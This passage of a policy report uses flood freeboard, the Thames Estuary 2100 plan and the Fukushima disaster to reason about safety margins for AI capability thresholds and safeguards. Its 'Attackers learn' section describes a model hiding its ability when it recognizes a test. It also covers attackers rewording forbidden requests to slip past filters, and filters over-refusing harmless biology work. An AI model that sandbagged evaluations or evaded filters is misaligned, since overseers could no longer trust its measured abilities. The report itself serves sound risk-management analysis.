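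Those figures rest on one forecasting group's judgments, and the 75% is very high, so the structure of the result is more useful than the numbers. The lab must plan for the lowest productivity of safety research that it cannot rule out, just as the robust rule must plan for the lowest threshold. If the lab knew that safety research was as productive as the central estimate suggests, it could finish the safety work in 7.5 months and the loss would fall to 4.1%. Delay can also help reduce such uncertainty. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) treats waiting as a way to learn about a technology's dangers while it is still possible to stop, and this learning offsets part of the loss.

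A developer shouldn't use one trigger for all safeguards, because their costs differ so much. Suppose a light filter costs 0.2 units per order of magnitude and a block on most biology costs 4. If being late with either costs 20, the ratios of the cost of being late to the cost of the safeguard are 100 and 5. With a σ of 1, the developer should switch on the filter 214x below the estimated threshold and the block 9x below it.

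### When stronger safeguards are the cheaper margin

So far the example has assumed that safeguards work perfectly once they are on. Suppose instead that they let through a tenth of the harm, and that the model will remain in use while effective compute grows by one order of magnitude past the threshold. The harm without safeguards would be 20 units, so 2 units get through. Stronger safeguards would prevent 1 of those 2 units for an extra 0.5 units, so each unit spent on strength prevents 2 units of harm.

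Lowering the trigger slightly saves 20*p*/(1 − *p*) for each unit spent, where *p* is again the chance of being late. For a developer with a sixfold margin and a σ of 1, *p* is 22% and the saving is 5.6, so it should lower the trigger first. The saving shrinks as the margin grows, falling to 2 at about 22x, and beyond that point strengthening the safeguards saves more per unit. If σ is 0.5, lowering the trigger saves only 1.3 per unit at the sixfold margin, so the developer should strengthen the safeguards first.

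Once a model has passed the lowest plausible threshold, the developer can no longer set an earlier trigger and can reduce the risk only by strengthening the safeguards or restricting who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model too dangerous for public access could be acceptable if only vetted users could reach it. Vetting can also reduce the harm from restricting a model too early, since legitimate biologists keep their access. Anthropic has begun a verification program that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards.

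Stronger safeguards don't have to block more legitimate work. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a test of how models screen genetic sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of toxins and 38% of harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of toxins, a difference that could be chance, but only 7% of harmless sequences. A developer that replaced a filter like Sonnet 5's with one like Opus 4.8's would get similar protection while refusing about a fifth as many harmless sequences.

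Blocking more requests can also add little protection. Wintermute and colleagues included 46 tasks that hid a hazard in attached data, such as a request to produce a protein that turned out to be a toxin. Nearly every system refused these less often than the routine tasks, apparently because the filters reacted to alarming words rather than to the biology. Widening such a filter would block more vaccine and antivenom research and still let the hidden toxin through. A safeguard that examined the attached sequence would use more computing per request, but it would protect against an attacker who knows which words to avoid.

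## Margins that change as evidence arrives

A developer that chooses a 47x margin today can change it later. New tests, records of misuse and better safeguards will all change how wide the margin should be, and the developer can decide in advance how to respond to them. Flood planners call this adaptive planning, and London has relied on it since 2012 to prepare for sea-level rise.

### First actions, signposts and triggers

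*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for making adaptive plans under deep uncertainty. It contrasts these with two kinds of fixed plan, one that is best for the most likely future and one that does acceptably in most plausible futures. Either fixed plan is likely to fail if the future differs from those the planners considered. An adaptive plan commits only to the first actions and sets out in advance how later actions will depend on events.

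Each action has a tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. Suppose a sea wall can cope with 30 centimeters of sea-level rise. It reaches its tipping point after 83 years if the sea rises 3.6 millimeters a year, but after 30 years if it rises 10 millimeters a year. Haasnoot and colleagues call the date when an action reaches its tipping point its sell-by date. Planners need to know this date only roughly, for example as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

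The planners then choose signposts, which are measurements to track, and give each one a trigger, the reading at which a prepared action must begin. The trigger must come early enough for workers to finish the new wall before the old one reaches its tipping point. Haasnoot and colleagues use "trigger" for the start of an action, but in this report a developer's trigger is the level at which stronger safeguards must already be in force. A developer therefore also needs a lower level at which it starts building them.

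The possible sequences of actions can be drawn like a subway map, with transfer stations where planners can switch between actions. In an example by Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can switch to any of four actions. Two of them work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Another lasts only about five years before planners must switch again. The fourth lasts the century in all but one scenario, so planners who choose it must watch for signs of that scenario and have a replacement ready.

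Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the Rhine delta, but only on paper. They acknowledged that it is hard to prove a planning method works, since nobody can run a competing plan alongside it for decades. The Thames plan, at least, has been through one full revision.

### The Thames plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, closes against storm tides. Together with 330 kilometers of walls and embankments, it protects 1.42 million people. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, expects to raise many of the walls this century and to upgrade or replace the barrier.

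The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes ten indicators the agency tracks, including sea level, the condition of the defenses, the number of people at risk and how often the barrier closes. At Southend-on-Sea, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimeters a year from 1911 to 2018, but by 3.6 millimeters a year from 1990 to 2018. Staff review the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

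The limit on barrier closures is an average of 50 a year, because more frequent closures would leave too little time for maintenance. The limit is an average because one stormy year can be misleading. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the barrier closed 50 times in 2013–14 alone, out of about 221 closures since 1982. Raising the walls upstream reduces closures because the agency can then let higher tides through.

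The Thames Estuary 2100 plan keeps the required heights of river walls fixed and changes the dates by which they must be reached. If the sea rises faster than expected, the owner of a wall must raise it sooner, but to the same height. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the plan's first full revision, which moved several deadlines.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
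|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier operating | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise walls upstream again | 2100 | 2090 |

The Environment Agency brought forward its choice of barrier to allow enough time for planning and approval. Until it chooses, it is keeping seven options open, four of which have very similar balances of costs and benefits, according to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. The drawback is that the agency needs rights to the land for every option in the meantime, and many others want the same land in the estuary.

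In August 2026 the Environment Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), its online collection of plan documents. Later that month, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion.

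If construction takes 30 years, a decision in 2040 is just in time for a barrier needed by 2070. But a barrier needed by 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed by 2050 required it in 2020. The same report projected 50 closures a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The agency replied publicly that it is assessing options, including an upgrade or replacement.

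Monitoring seems to have worked here, since officials noticed that the gates were closing more often than planned. But they may have too little time left to respond. Rosanes adds that nobody has settled how to pay for a replacement, and that some in the agency doubt that it can get enough landowners to cooperate on the upstream walls.

### How long a margin lasts

A developer that has nothing ready when a model reaches its trigger has only the margin itself in which to build the safeguards. If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a margin of *M* lasts

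ln *M* / ln *g* years

The table gives the result in months for three growth rates. Fourfold growth could come from more training compute alone, and twelvefold growth could come from the same increase in compute combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. Ninefold growth is Anthropic's example of normal progress.

| Margin | 4x a year | 9x a year | 12x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (a sixfold buffer after a fourfold gap between tests) | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
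| 6x | 15.5 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 47x (probability rule, σ = 1) | 33 | 21 | 19 |
| 72x (robust rule) | 37 | 23 | 21 |

These times assume that the base-case estimate of the threshold is right, and they depend on a growth rate that can change quickly. A sixfold margin in the length of cyber tasks would have lasted 21 months on the AI Security Institute's first estimate of the doubling time, but only 12 months on its revised estimate.

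Building safeguards can take longer than a sixfold margin lasts. Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023 and first activated them in May 2025, 20 months later. At ninefold annual growth, effective compute increases 39-fold in that time. A developer that started only at the trigger and also took 20 months would use up a sixfold margin in about 10 months.

The work probably doesn't have to take twenty months, because Anthropic had no model that needed the safeguards for most of that period and can now reuse much of what it built. A new filter can take much less time. For example, Anthropic estimated that a better biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 would take weeks or months. At ninefold annual growth, a three-month project needs a margin of only 1.7x.

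A developer needs one allowance for a badly estimated threshold and another for building time, and on this scale the two multiply. A developer that needed 47x for uncertainty and 39x for construction would need about 1,800x altogether. Few developers would accept that if it meant restricting users from the start, but they can build safeguards early and switch them on later. With the trigger at 100 units of effective compute, the developer could start a 20-month security project at 2.6 units and a three-month filter project at 58, then switch both on at 100. Until then, the work would take money and engineers' time but wouldn't block any requests from biologists.

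A developer could follow the Thames plan, which fixes heights but lets dates move, by keeping the trigger at 100 units and revising only the point at which work must begin. If growth rose from ninefold to twelvefold a year, the 20-month project would have to start at 1.6 units instead of 2.6.

The developer would have to review its plan far more often than the Environment Agency does. At 3.6 millimeters a year, the sea rises 1.8 centimeters between five-yearly reviews. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months and grows about 59,000-fold in five years.

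### When waiting to learn is unsafe

Adaptive planning works only if people can still act after they learn more. For the house in Selinsgrove, acting later is expensive. Lifting it to FEMA's recommended minimum would cost about $145,000, and lifting it again would cost about the same. Going straight to the higher level costs $152,000. The extra $7,000 is worth paying if there is more than a 5% chance of needing the second lift, or 11% if that lift would come in 20 years and the owner discounts future costs at 4% a year.

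Waiting makes more sense for the Thames walls. The Environment Agency plans to raise them in stages because the work is expensive, affects wildlife and views, and depends on how fast the sea rises. Filters on a model that runs on a developer's own servers are even easier to adjust, since the developer can widen or narrow them without changing the model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights and people have copies, it can't recall them or make anyone install a better filter. Its margin on the day of release must therefore allow for everything users may later get out of the model with new tools, further training and larger computing budgets. If users find a technique that improves the model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, a sixfold margin permanently shrinks to 1.2x. Offering the model through its own servers first would let the developer wait for more evidence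 before deciding whether to publish the weights.

Stolen weights can't be recovered either, and the thief chooses when to take them. A developer therefore can't wait for a successful theft to show that it needs better security. The protection has to be in place before the weights are worth stealing, which may be partway through training.

A safety margin can also shrink while a developer waits for a study. Hong and colleagues' paper on their laboratory trial appeared about six months after the trial ended. A developer that kept scaling up its models at the ninefold annual rate during those six months would see a sixfold margin shrink to twofold.

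With the 20-to-1 costs in the worked example, the developer should keep its safeguards on while it waits if it thinks the chance that the model is past the threshold is about 5% or higher.

### Which way the revisions go

The main argument for a revisable margin is that the first choice will almost certainly be wrong. If London had kept to its 2012 schedule, it would have raised its upstream walls 15 years later than the agency now thinks necessary. A developer may also accept a wider margin at the start if it knows it can narrow it once the evidence improves. If every increase were permanent, the developer's staff would have good reason to resist each one.

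A margin open to revision may shrink whenever it becomes inconvenient. The 2023 Thames plan moved some deadlines earlier and none later. By contrast, AI companies have withdrawn their numerical buffers and in one case raised a threshold, and US presidents have twice revoked the federal flood standard. Some of those changes had good reasons, but a developer under commercial pressure can nearly always find a reason to reduce its margin.

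A well-chosen margin will also look too wide most of the time. Under the probability rule in the worked example, the safeguards come on early in about 95% of cases. Staff who see this several times in a row may conclude that the margin is excessive, even though they designed it to work this way. Mengesha's March 2026 paper, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws on the literature on deep uncertainty and warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards.

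Competition between developers adds to the pressure. Mengesha points out that Anthropic has allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. He says the provision is conditional and transparent, as he thinks such rules should be, but notes that it relaxes a commitment and does not limit the harm. If two developers each adopted such a provision, a lapse by one could release both from their commitments.

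Uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation harder too. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. AI companies are very different from players in a game, but they face a similar incentive. A developer that doubts its rivals will hold back has less reason to keep a wide margin itself.

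### Naming the evidence in advance

Mengesha mainly objects that safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. Each company has its own triggers, but the others don't know how it would respond if one were met. He proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file if-then plans before a crisis. Each plan would state what would prompt action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and the standards for auditing the plans. Organizations might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

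He designed the registry for emergencies, but a developer could use the same kind of filing to protect a safety margin. The developer could widen the margin at once, on its own authority. To narrow it, the developer would need evidence of a kind it had named in advance, and outside reviewers would have to agree that the evidence matched that description.

Suppose a developer wants to cut its σ from 1 to 0.5, which would reduce its margin from 47x to 7x under the probability rule. It could be required to file a record of its past predictions about how capable new models would be, and to base σ on the highest spread of errors consistent with that record at 95% confidence. If ten predictions had a measured spread of 0.5, the true spread could be as high as 0.82, assuming independent errors that follow a bell curve. The margin would then be 24x, or 12x if thirty predictions had the same measured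 spread. The developer could therefore reduce its margin by building up a record, but a few lucky predictions wouldn't be enough. Even a long record would cover only errors about the models, so the developer would still have to allow separately for doubt about how much ability an attacker needs.

A filing could also rule out weak studies. The developer could commit in advance to count a null result only if the trial tested models about as capable as the developer's own and had at least an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial by Hong and colleagues would not qualify, because its chance of detecting such an effect was about 36%.

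Outside review has weaknesses too. Mengesha expects that some organizations would file detailed plans they had no ability or intention to carry out, and that companies or officials might capture the panel that sets the scenarios. Reviewers would also need access to test results that a company has commercial and security reasons to keep secret. He suggests tiered access, with the scenarios open to many and the responses restricted to those who need them. He also argues for starting soon with an imperfect system rather than waiting for a perfect one, because the participants need practice.

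A rule that makes margins easy to widen and hard to narrow could also backfire, since a developer that expects a long dispute over every reduction may start with a smaller margin. One solution is to treat precautionary increases separately. A developer that widens its margin because of a worrying test could specify at the same time what result would let it return to the earlier margin. Reviewers would then only have to decide whether that result had been obtained, and the developer would have less reason to hesitate after the next worrying test.

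## Where the comparison with floods fails

A developer can copy the Thames plan's fixed levels and movable dates even if AI risk has little else in common with flooding. Copying freeboard is riskier, because it assumes that the developer's uncertainty, costs and possible harm behave roughly as they do on a floodplain. The two cases differ in seven ways, some of which call for a wider margin and others for tools that a homeowner doesn't need.

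### AI has no record of catastrophes

Suppose a river has not passed a certain height in 80 years of records. If the yearly floods are independent, an engineer can be 95% confident that the chance of passing that height in any one year is below 3.7%. At the same confidence level, three years without an AI catastrophe rule out only a yearly chance above 63%. Even that overstates the evidence, because AI models change every few months, much faster than a river does.

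At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI companies together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. The OECD's summary of the discussion has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Koessler and colleagues had already noted that US aviation regulators want the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing to be at most one in a billion per flight hour. Participants thought a similar number would be hard to set for AI because the systems are new and constantly changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and general-purpose systems have so many uses.

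Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair point about choosing a target, which a society can do before it has any accident data. But nuclear engineers can check whether a plant meets the target by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, and there are no comparable rates for most of the steps by which an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe.

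Flood planners sometimes lack records too, and a missing record can mislead them. In the 1960s, the designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had no records of tsunami heights at the site and no evidence of earthquakes just offshore. They designed for a wave of 3.1 meters, the height that a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's review of the plant's 2011 disaster, the lack of data on nearby earthquakes supported the low figure.

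Common practice at the time was to allow for a short record by assuming an earthquake stronger than any recorded in the region, at the closest possible distance. The assessment for the plant's first two reactors left out that allowance. Between 2007 and 2009, the plant's operator, TEPCO, tried a method that did not rely only on local history. TEPCO assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the coast and predicted a wave of around 15 meters. The largest wave in March 2011 reached 14 to 15 meters.

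A developer shouldn't treat the absence of AI catastrophes as evidence that the threshold is far away. It can't fit a curve to events that haven't happened, so it needs another method, such as testing its margin against every threshold it can't rule out. It will usually also need a wider margin, because its estimate is very uncertain.

### Developers choose to approach the threshold

A house with its floor at the BFE has a 1% chance of flooding this year, whether or not it flooded last year. A dangerous-capability threshold lies at some unknown level, and developers move toward it by training more capable models rather than reaching it at random.

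A long run without floods should make a homeowner more confident, but each model that stays below a dangerous-capability threshold can make the next one more likely to cross it. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next three orders of magnitude of effective compute, and a developer advances by half an order, or about threefold, with each model. The first model has a one-in-six chance of crossing the threshold. If it doesn't, the threshold must lie in the remaining two and a half orders, so the second model has a one-in-five chance. If none of the first four models crosses it, the fifth has a one-in-two chance. The risk would rise more slowly if the threshold might also lie far beyond this range.

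A developer can also take smaller steps, test after each one and stop, whereas a homeowner cannot hold back a river while a builder raises the house. If the developer advances by half an order of magnitude at a time and its tests are accurate, it will discover a crossing when it is, on average, a quarter of an order of magnitude past the threshold, and halving the steps would halve that distance. This difference is therefore a reason to control the pace of training more than to widen the margin.

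That control has limits, since a developer that stops can't stop its rivals. Chance also matters once a model has passed the threshold, because someone still has to attempt an attack and succeed. If a model creates a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, the chance over five years is about 23%, calculated the same way as a house's chance of flooding over the life of a mortgage. A developer could pass the threshold and see nothing go wrong for several years.

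### Feet add up, but capabilities don't

A town that wants one foot of freeboard for waves and another for future building can require two feet. An AI developer can't combine its allowances so easily. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that a system's capabilities depend on its context, prompts and connected tools. A tenfold allowance for better prompts and tools could be too small for hacking and unnecessary for a task where extra effort hardly helps.

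Training compute offers a single scale, but most experts surveyed in 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) agreed that a compute threshold should not be the only test of whether a system's risk is unacceptable. Some of the 166 experts warned that developers can game such thresholds.

A developer therefore needs a separate trigger for each dangerous ability, and having many triggers is a reason to widen the margin on each. Suppose there are ten, each with a 5% chance of coming too late. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one comes too late is 40%. To be 95% confident that none of the ten comes too late, a developer whose estimates have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude would need a margin of about 370x for each, compared with 44x for a single trigger. The same arithmetic applies to the separate stretches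 of a long levee.

Floods have more than one dimension too. The IAEA's *Design Considerations for Nuclear Power Plants Against Tsunamis* (2025) lists ten ways a tsunami can strain a plant, including the force of moving water, collisions with floating debris, and erosion around foundations. The sea can also draw back and leave the plant's cooling intakes dry, which no wall can prevent. Engineers still express the height of a sea wall in meters and deal with the other dangers separately. An AI developer could likewise use one main measure and additional tests, but no AI measure yet predicts harm as well as water depth predicts damage to a house.

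### Attackers learn and water doesn't

A well-maintained levee that holds back a 20-foot flood will probably hold back the next flood of that height. But a filter that stopped every attack last month can fail this month because someone has found a new way to word a forbidden request.

Attackers can also try far more often than floods occur. A levee with a 1% yearly chance of failing faces one flood season a year. Someone who sends a model 300 requests in an afternoon, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since many are variations on the same trick, but an attacker can learn from each failure and improve later attempts.

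A wider margin means the safeguards start earlier, but it doesn't make them harder to defeat. If they are running while the model is still below the threshold, the developer can find and repair their weaknesses before a failure could be catastrophic. To do this, the developer has to watch for successful attacks, pay outsiders to attempt them and fix the weaknesses they reveal, which are also the main ways to defend against adaptive attackers.

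Flood engineers also have to plan for the weakest spot, because water flows over a levee first at its lowest point. But that point stays where it is until someone repairs it, and an engineer can find it with a survey.

A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test is harder to allow for than a faulty river gauge, whose errors don't depend on whether anyone is reading it. If tests understated every model's ability by a factor of five, a developer could build that factor into its margin. But if the amount depends on whether a model recognizes the test, past errors are little help in predicting the next one, and a more capable model may hide more of its ability. The developer then needs evidence from outside formal tests, such as records of what the model has done in ordinary use, and should investigate an unexpectedly low score before accepting it.

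### A small excess can cause a disaster

Each extra foot of water in a house does more damage, but a small error in the floor's height has a limited cost.

Other structures fail suddenly. The IAEA calls it a "cliff edge effect" when a small change in conditions abruptly pushes a nuclear plant into a severely abnormal state. Flooding is a common cause of these effects. After visiting Fukushima, an IAEA expert mission (2011) concluded that equipment failures in a flood are "generally not incremental".

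TEPCO raised its estimates of the largest likely tsunami several times before the disaster, but not by nearly enough. The table compares the heights it planned for with the height of the actual wave.

| Fukushima Daiichi | Height in meters |
|---|---|
| Original design wave | 3.1 |
| Wave that the seawalls could stop | 5.5 |
| Expected wave, as revised after 2002 | 5.7 |
| TEPCO's estimate in 2009 | 6.1 |
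| Ground level at reactors 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Largest wave on March 11, 2011 | 14–15 |

The last figure is the run-up, the height the water reached at its farthest point inland. TEPCO (2011) calculated a height of about 13 meters at the plant's tide gauge, which is one reason published figures differ.

The earthquake had already cut off the plant's outside electricity, and its emergency diesel generators had started as designed. The seawalls stopped the first wave, which was 4 to 5 meters high. About ten minutes later, the second went over them and flooded the buildings. Only one of the 13 generators kept supplying power. Two others seemed undamaged but could not supply power because the water had ruined their electrical equipment in a basement. Without power for cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted, and the authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometers.

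A typical freeboard would not have prevented this. Adding the three feet that FEMA normally requires for river levees to TEPCO's 2009 estimate gives 7 meters, about half the height of the wave. At Onagawa, another nuclear plant on the same coast, the main buildings stood on ground 13.8 meters high and the wave reached about 13 meters, according to figures from the American Nuclear Society. That clearance of about 0.8 meters was enough for the reactors to shut down safely. An extra 3 meters of ground at Fukushima Daiichi would still have left the buildings in the water.

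TEPCO also had a warning that it didn't act on. After its trial calculation gave a wave of around 15 meters, it asked Japan's civil engineering society to review the method, and the review was still under way when the tsunami struck. The IAEA found that TEPCO took no interim measures and that the regulator didn't require it to act promptly. TEPCO could have moved some generators and their electrical equipment to higher ground without being certain about the 15 meters.

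It isn't clear that harm rises sharply when an AI model crosses a capability threshold. In a long cyberattack, a small improvement at each step can turn almost certain failure into likely success. But harm from misuse also depends on how many people try and how well victims defend themselves, so total harm may rise gradually even when one model's test results jump. A sharp rise is more likely where the developer can't undo a mistake, as when someone steals a model's weights.

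A developer that fears a cliff, where being even slightly late causes the full loss, should keep a wider margin and add layers of protection. In the worked example, a cliff roughly doubled the margins under the probability rule. For nuclear plants, the IAEA recommends checking what happens in waves larger than the design wave and assuming that the barriers fail one after another. It considers at least two independent barriers prudent, such as a sea wall and watertight buildings, and suggests placing an extra emergency power supply on high ground.

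The barriers have to be independent for this to work. Two barriers that each fail 10% of the time will fail together 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but up to 10% of the time if one cause defeats both. A disguised request might get past both a filter and the model's training to refuse. Limiting access to vetted users adds a different kind of barrier, because disguising a request doesn't get an attacker past an identity check.

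### The developer pays and others benefit

A homeowner who builds higher gets a house that is less likely to flood and usually pays less for insurance. FEMA's *Building Higher in Flood Zones* estimates that two feet of freeboard adds about $240 a year to the mortgage payments on a new house and can save more than $1,000 a year in premiums on a river floodplain. Those figures predate FEMA's current pricing system, but LSU AgCenter's *What is Risk Rating 2.0?* says a higher first floor still lowers the premium.

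FEMA also rewards whole communities. FEMA's *Community Rating System* describes a voluntary program in which more than 1,500 communities earn points for exceeding NFIP requirements through 19 kinds of activity, such as better maps, stricter building rules and flood warnings. Every 500 points adds 5 percentage points to the discount on residents' flood insurance, up to 45%. The discount depends on the community's rating, so an owner can't raise it just by building higher, but an owner whose building breaks the local floodplain rules can lose the discount.

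An AI developer has no comparable discount. It pays for early safeguards, but most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been harmed. The worked example assumed that the loss from being late was 20 times the loss from being early, counting harm to everyone. If a quarter of that harm fell on the developer, its own ratio would be 5, and its preferred margin under the probability rule would fall from 47x to 9x when the standard deviation is one order of magnitude. If it bore 5% of the harm, the ratio would be 1, and a purely selfish developer would do best with no margin.

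Competition makes this worse when nobody knows where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the problem with 400 people in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few to reach a threshold, every player lost about €15, which represented a climate catastrophe.

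When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, they avoided the loss in 18 of 20 games. In another 20 games, they knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and cooperation broke down. The loss was certain in 16 of those games and at least 80% likely in the other four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

The reason becomes clearer in a second experiment, with 500 students. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the range in which the threshold could lie. An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5-cent payment. If the range is 10 chips wide and the group is within it, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, it cuts the chance by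 a twentieth, which is worth only 75 cents. Buying the chip stops being worthwhile for a selfish player once the range is wider than

€15 / €0.95 = 15.8 chips

The results changed sharply on either side of that width.

| Threshold, in chips | Outcome in ten groups | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 avoided it for certain, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
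| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 1 had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

The width of 15.8 chips doesn't carry over to AI because it depends on the stakes, and a loss ten times as large would allow a range ten times as wide. The players were also students who made one real decision for small sums, and they knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier experiments had given players known probabilities, unlike the ambiguous thresholds it studied. Hurlstone, White and Newell report in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* that later research found cooperation also suffers when the odds are unknown.

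Their own experiment, with 750 people, was more encouraging. Uncertainty didn't significantly reduce contributions when groups had to give up about half their money to reach the expected threshold, but it did when they had to give up three-quarters. Developers may therefore cooperate more readily on cheap filters than on long delays. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

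Better measurement could help, but it might have to be very precise. In an earlier experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, a warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds by 70% had no effect, while one that narrowed it by 90% more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss. Developers are unlikely to locate a biological threshold that precisely any time soon. Also, a generous player in the experiments could make up for a selfish one, but a careful AI developer can't cancel the harm from a rival's unsafe model.

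Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so joining became the better choice for each country. Governments could require every AI developer that sells in their markets to keep a minimum safety margin. An insurance discount like FEMA's would be another incentive, but insurers would have trouble pricing it without a record of losses.

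Developers have some private reasons to be careful, since a catastrophe could bring lawsuits, drive away customers and harm their own staff. Floodplain owners don't bear all the harm from their choices either, because building on a floodplain can raise flood levels on a neighbor's land. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it is large enough that a margin developers set voluntarily will probably be narrower than society would want.

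### Protection can invite more risk

A levee stops small floods, so people build behind it. Under what is called the levee effect, a flood that exceeds the levee then has more people and property in its path than if the levee had never existed. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* gives the example of Char Jabbar, a village in Bangladesh where new levees in 1964 encouraged many people to settle. In 1970 a cyclone pushed water over the levees, and about 6,000 people died. We can't tell from the death toll how many would have died without the levees, but many of the victims might have lived elsewhere.

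Regulations can strengthen the effect. In *Unnatural Disaster*, Larry Buss of the Army Corps of Engineers explains that once a levee meets the NFIP's requirements, floodplain management behind it ends and new development can go ahead as if the floodplain no longer existed.

A levee can do more harm than good if enough building follows. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of flooding from 1% to 0.2%. If the value of the property behind it then grows more than fivefold, the expected yearly loss is higher than before. The same could happen with AI safeguards. Suppose they prevent 90% of the harm a model could do. If the developer relies on them to release a model that could do more than ten times as much harm as its previous one, the public is worse off than it was with the weaker model and no safeguards.

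A line on a map can have a similar effect without any levee. Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024) argue in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* that the boundary of the 100-year floodplain encourages building in and near places that flood. ASFPM's *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth* reports that they studied more than 2,300 counties and found as much as 24% of all development within 250 meters of the floodplain. People have other reasons to live near water, so that percentage alone doesn't prove that the line attracted them. But a buyer could easily assume that a house just outside the line is safe.

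A published trigger could encourage developers to scale up to it in the same way. A company that might otherwise have stopped well short of the trigger could treat everything below it as approved and train a model that falls just under it. The company might also interpret its test results in its own favor. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

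Still, developers already have strong commercial reasons to train more capable models, so a trigger may not change their plans much. Building models that fall just below the trigger is also fairly harmless if a wide margin keeps it far below the true threshold. The greater danger is that a company will treat its safeguards as permission to build much more capable models, as builders treat a levee as permission to develop the land behind it.

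Because of the levee effect, requirements should increase in stages, so that a model just below the trigger still needs some protection and one far above it needs much more than the first set of safeguards. Developers should also have to justify each large increase in capability, even after the safeguards are in place. The levee effect doesn't determine how large the margin should be.

### What survives the differences

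The reasoning behind freeboard still applies to AI capability thresholds. If acting too late does much more harm than acting too early, a planner should act before capability reaches the best estimate of the threshold, and earlier still when that estimate is poor. This holds even without flood records or a common unit of capability, and the possibility of sudden jumps in capability is a further reason to act early. Attackers may defeat the safeguards and rivals may cross the threshold first, but neither is usually a reason to delay safeguards. The exception is a halt to training that would only give the lead to a less careful company, which is Anthropic's argument against promising to pause alone.

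Stating the estimate and the margin separately also applies to AI. In a town that requires floors to be two feet above the base flood elevation, anyone can see how much of a floor's height comes from the flood estimate and how much from caution. An AI developer can likewise publish an estimate and a margin for each dangerous capability, even if the estimate is only a range. It can't take the size of its margin from flood standards, because a foot of freeboard has no equivalent in AI.
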